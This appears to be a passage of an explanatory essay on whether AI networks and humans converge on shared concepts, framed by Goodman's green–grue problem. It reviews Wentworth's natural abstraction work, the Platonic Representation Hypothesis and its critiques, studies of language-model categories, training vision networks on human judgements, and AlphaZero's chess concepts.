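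This is plausible but needs testing. By early 2023, more than three years after the work began, nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis. Wentworth had made some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and said he wanted to get the theory right first. The theory has improved since then. Earlier results held only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas the 2025 theorem gives explicit error bounds for finite cases. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

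### Different senses and different goals

Minds might also share concepts only when they are already alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", even if many of the objects around it are blue. A system with unlimited memory may not need summaries. A game can isolate the effect of goals by giving two players the same view of the board and equally small memories. The board has 36 squares, each randomly black or white at the start.

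- One scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, so a short program for playing well will use the concept "top half".
- The other scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle, so its program will use "middle" and has no need for "top half".

If the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it becomes much less interesting.

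One reply is that a capable mind can learn concepts it doesn't need for its own goals. If both players used the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict the other's moves. Deaf-blind people have learned to follow speech by touching a speaker's face, so minds can learn the same concepts through different senses.

The board game is also a poor test because its squares start out random. No square carries information about any other, so a latent has nothing to explain, and all the categories come from the scoring. In the real world, one emerald does carry information about the next. The game still shows that goals can produce concepts that no natural latent accounts for, and a trained network may have many of these.

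### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thinks that if Yudkowsky were right, people could not reliably give a powerful AI instructions or understand its internal variables, because nothing inside it would correspond to what they meant. In that case, he would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He gives a 10 to 20% probability that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

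Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than that description. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the natural world that any good predictor has to model. He expects an AI's concepts about possible actions to differ more from ours, and what he calls reflective concepts to differ most. The boundaries of a reflective concept depend on the workings of the mind that uses it. "Easy to understand" is an example, because an AI may have nothing like human effort. He also counts human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as reflective concepts.

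One answer to Yudkowsky is that human minds are part of an AI's environment, so a system that predicts people well will need to represent what they want, even if it wants something else. The theorem suggests a way to test this. A person's values would be a natural latent if separate samples of her behaviour each nearly determined them and had nothing else in common. But people often praise one thing and choose another, so records of what someone says and what she does may suggest different values.

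Yudkowsky also suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about training than about concepts. He doubted that training could make an AI pursue human values, even if they had a short translation into the AI's concepts. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve this either, so he doubted that they differed much there. As for concepts, the theorem applies only to things that both predictors observe and predict alike. Electrons fit that description much better than "easy to understand" does, so the theorem gives the most support where Yudkowsky already expects agreement.

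## Human language, human judgements and measured agreement

The translation theorem leaves open how closely the concepts of real networks match those of real people. Four things might make them match more closely: networks and people observe the same world, many networks learn from human text, engineers can train networks on human judgements, and engineers can vary the conditions of training. Each might affect only the cases on which people already have a verdict, or also cases on which they have none. People can have a verdict on a case nobody has examined. For example, nearly everyone expects the first emerald of 2036 to be green.

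### Ten nearest neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Plato compared ordinary perception to watching shadows on a cave wall. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world, so a network that learns from enough of either should arrive at much the same model of that world.

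Two networks store different numbers, so nobody can compare their internal variables directly. Huh and colleagues compared which things each network treats as similar:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Run the pictures through a vision network. For each picture, list the ten others whose internal numbers are closest to its own.
3. Do the same for the captions with a language model.
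4. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common.

Identical lists would score 1, and unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. At that score, the picture list and the caption list shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

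They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence in an idealized world. The world is a series of events, and each type of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best such network makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

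log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If a and b occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 4, or two bits. Relabelling the events one for one does not change their probabilities, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from text should learn the same similarities.

A detector that records both grue and the date also relabels the events one for one. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect agreement about how events are related, but not about whether the variable is "green" rather than "grue".

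Colour was one of their test cases. They estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the results with similarities from language models. Both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. This is good evidence that a network can learn about colour from text alone. It is weaker evidence that images and text lead to the same arrangement independently, because people who see colours wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to suit human eyes.

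### Inflated scores and coarse agreement

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which similarity scores can make larger networks seem more alike than they are. First, some measures compare all the distances between items at once, and these scores rise when a network stores more numbers per item, even if the two networks are unrelated. Second, researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 offer 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores will be well above the average.

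Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that pictures go with the wrong ones, and recompute the score many times in exactly the same way. If 95% of the shuffled scores are at or below a threshold τ, a raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure based on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them.

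Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the agreement about neighbours. A collection of only 1,024 pictures may contain few cars, so both networks match a photograph of a car to the same ones because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the networks can find different but sensible matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision network and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

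Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the picture–text agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text held steady when the list of neighbours was 1% of the collection instead of ten items. Vision and language networks therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

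The difference remained with longer captions. On another set of photographs, adding detail improved agreement until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then had little effect. On a measure that ranks all the distances, agreement between pictures and captions reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision networks.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply to this work, shows that a fixed number of neighbours becomes a stricter test as the collection grows, so the fall in the score is at least partly an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues accept that the test gets stricter, but point out that pairs of the same kind still pass it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much detail two networks must share for their representations to count as the same.

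Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision network was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 with long, careful ones. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the careful captions to about a tenth of their length. Ability at school mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. With good captions the neighbour score passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results concern agreement on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues already accept.

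Agreement is much stronger when both sides work with the same kind of material:

- **Vision networks.** Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with very different designs share a set of internal dimensions, and that the shared dimensions match human brain activity best. Keeping fewer than ten of them hardly changes a network's resemblance to the brain.
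- **Human brains.** *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) maps different people's brain responses to pictures into one common space, using a single rotation for each person. Given one person's response to a picture, the method ranked another person's response to the same picture first 82% of the time.
- **Text.** *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a program that translates one text network's internal numbers into another's without any examples of matching pairs. It worked well enough to extract information about diseases from the stored numbers for patient records.

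The text result is an actual translation, close to what Wentworth and Lorell's theorem permits in principle. But all these networks learned from material that people produced, and similar training may explain some of their agreement, as it may for the adversarial images that fool many networks.

Philosophers have asked what even complete agreement would show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates the modest claim that networks converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality. It argues that the hypothesis needs a better account of what a representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that the appeal to a deeper reality is unmotivated.

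The modest claim is not enough to choose between green and grue, because every photograph and caption in these tests dates from before t. For all of them, a network that stored grue would have the same nearest neighbours as one that stored green, so comparing the two networks would give a score of 1. Rotating a network's internal variables also leaves the score unchanged, so the score cannot detect the mixing of colour and size in Locatello and colleagues' proof. A shared world does push predictors towards the same broad groups of things they have observed, but their agreement about a new kind of case depends on shared biases, which none of these scores measures.

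### What a model can learn from human text

Under Goodman's rules, we choose between predicates by consulting the record of past predictions, and human text contains a very large part of that record. Text also contains people's judgements about things nobody has examined, which a collection of photographs does not. Novels set in the next century describe green grass, and chemistry books explain the colour of emeralds without mentioning a date. A language model that continues text as people would write it will therefore predict that the first emerald of 2036 is green.

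Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined how closely a model's categories match human ones, using data from psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The experimenters had asked people how good an example each item was of its category, such as a robin or a bat for "bird".

Shani and colleagues took the numbers that more than 40 language models store for each item and used a standard program to sort the items into the same number of groups as people had. They then scored how closely each model's groups matched people's, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the numbers a model stores for a word on its own, and about 0.55 for those at the best layer inside the network. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat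 models a hundred times its size.

The models did much worse at telling good examples from poor ones. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the numbers for "robin" should be closer to those for "bird" than the numbers for "penguin" are. The correlation between closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind that chatbots use. The layers that grouped items best matched the human ratings less well than the models' first layer did.

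According to one influential theory, people classify an unfamiliar thing by comparing it with typical members of a category. Two classifiers can agree on every familiar bird and still disagree about an unfamiliar one if they differ on which birds are typical.

However, a network might store typicality in some way other than the closeness between two lists of numbers, so a model could still give the human answer when asked whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird. Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

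They also report that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. Their measure is the sum of two quantities. The first is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. If sixteen items fall into two groups of eight, this is log₂ 16 − log₂ 8 = 1 bit, and with four groups of four it is 2 bits. The second is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group. A lower total is better, and the language models' groups scored lower than the human categories.

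Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that people give up compactness for flexibility. But the sorting program chooses groups to make those squared distances small, so its groups have an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about human thought than the typicality results.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, studied models' choices instead of stored numbers. They showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million answers, using a set of 1,854 objects that allows about a billion different triples. They found 66 dimensions that together predicted the choices and grouped the objects much as people do. The dimensions also correlated strongly with activity in parts of the brain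 that respond to particular categories. According to Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, models trained on images as well as text made choices more like people's.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found human-like structure in language models that had to work out a concept from its context. The more favourable results do not contradict the findings on typicality, because they come from models performing tasks, while Shani and colleagues measured how models store isolated words and categories.

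In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features such as emotion but poorly on features related to the senses and movement. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to its additional training on images. Both models are now several generations old. The poor match on sensory features is compatible with models learning the right arrangement of colours from text, because someone can learn that green lies between yellow and blue without learning much about what seeing is like.

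Odd-one-out answers also don't show which concepts a model uses for other tasks. A model that has learned how people talk can predict the human choice, much as the human simulator in the vault example predicts what a person would believe. A model trained on text probably contains a good copy of human categories, but it is less clear that it will use them when it predicts protein structures or controls a machine. For cases that people have never discussed or could not judge, the text contains no human judgements to copy, so the model's answers depend on its other biases.

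### Training on human judgements

Engineers can also change a network's concepts directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) did this for vision networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They noticed that such networks group closely related things sensibly but often miss broader relations. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background.

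Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a small set of them to train a teacher:

1. They adjusted a large vision network until its distances between pictures predicted which of three objects people call the odd one out. It matched people on 61.7% of new triples. Since people disagree with one another, even a perfect predictor could reach only about 66.7%, and guessing would give 33.3%.
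2. They used the teacher to group a large collection of photographs, and drew new triples from the groups.
3. The teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out.
4. They trained other vision networks to reproduce those probabilities.

They then collected new human judgements at three levels. Coarse questions compare very different things, fine questions compare things in the same category, and boundary questions ask which picture belongs to a different category from the other two. The table shows how often the networks agreed with the majority of people.

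| Level | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score above the human figure because it predicts the majority answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority. The largest gain was on coarse questions, where the original networks were weakest. The trained networks' predictions were also less certain for triples that people took longer to answer.

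Networks also did better at other tasks once they agreed more with people. The researchers gave networks one labelled example of each category and tested them on ten sets of pictures. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one network was 2.7 times as accurate as before at identifying breeds of pets. All the networks improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs chosen because they fool networks but not people.

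Another test by Muttenthaler and colleagues is closer to Goodman's problem. The networks learned a category from some of its subgroups and then had to recognize it in subgroups missing from the training data, as if someone learned "dog" from terriers and had to apply it to poodles. The networks trained on human judgements did consistently better, which is evidence that human judgements can improve generalization to new subgroups, not just to new examples from familiar ones.

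Still, the researchers could mark the network's answers only because the cases that were new to it were familiar to people, who already know that a poodle is a dog. This training also has no direct effect on a switch at t, because every human judgement comes from before t. A teacher that would change its answers in 2036 could have passed every test. A network that sees only photographs is unlikely to switch on that date, but it could more easily learn a rule that depends on a new type of camera. Odd-one-out judgements about photographs from old cameras would not remove that rule.

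### Changing the camera and the date

A network can keep a rule that depends on the camera only while the camera stays the same. If ten yes-or-no inputs were constant during training, changing them one at a time covers eleven of the 1,024 combinations. This would expose a rule that reverses its answers whenever the camera changes, but not one that reverses them only when the camera and the supplier change together. If engineers instead set all ten inputs at random for every photograph, they would need about 7,700 photographs on average to cover every combination. With thirty inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so they would have to rely on the network's bias toward simple rules for most of them.

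Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that must do more tasks should have more similar representations. They compared 78 vision networks and found that those that could solve more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations. This fits the argument, but capable networks may be alike for other reasons, such as similar training data. Extra tasks also don't help to distinguish green from grue if all their data come from before t.

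An engineer can also use false dates to train the emerald classifier, not just to test it. If she gives the stones random dates and leaves their labels unchanged, the setting that computes grue will make mistakes in training, and the fitting procedure will correct it. This constrains cases unlike any seen, because it affects the network's answer for every stone with a later date. The method requires a person to judge that the date does not matter, but not to judge each stone. If that judgement is wrong, the network will learn the mistake. For example, an engineer who shuffled the seasons recorded for photographs of mountain hares would teach a network to ignore the season, even though it causes the hares' coats to turn white.

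The result of a real change to the environment does not depend on human judgement in this way. A robot that moves a stone under a different lamp can observe what happens even if no one predicted it. The orbit-predicting transformer was trained only on observations of simulated planets, and it extrapolated badly when researchers used it to predict forces. Learning from the results of actions might produce concepts that generalize better, but there is little evidence for this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) investigates whether networks that predict the results of actions also come to resemble one another, and describes the question as largely unexplored. Experiments that change the environment can reveal that a concept depends on some condition only if someone can vary that condition today, so they cannot reveal a dependence on the date t.

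### Chess concepts that people lacked

All these comparisons have used human concepts as the standard, but people sometimes have the worse concept. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its internal numbers. Human language cannot explain this. Sharing the rules of chess and the goal of winning seems to have been enough to produce a good deal of overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and those of human players.

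In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for concepts that were both new to people and teachable. Their method did not need to be told in advance what the concepts were. Four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrate the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

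A difference between a network's concepts and ours is not always a defect in the network, and people can sometimes learn the concepts they lack. But the AlphaZero study included only four people and deliberately selected concepts that could be taught, so it gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to check a new concept, because a player can try it in a game and see whether it helps her win, without needing an earlier human verdict about the position. The same method would mislead a student of emeralds before 2036, because every stone the student examined would confirm that "grue" was worth learning.
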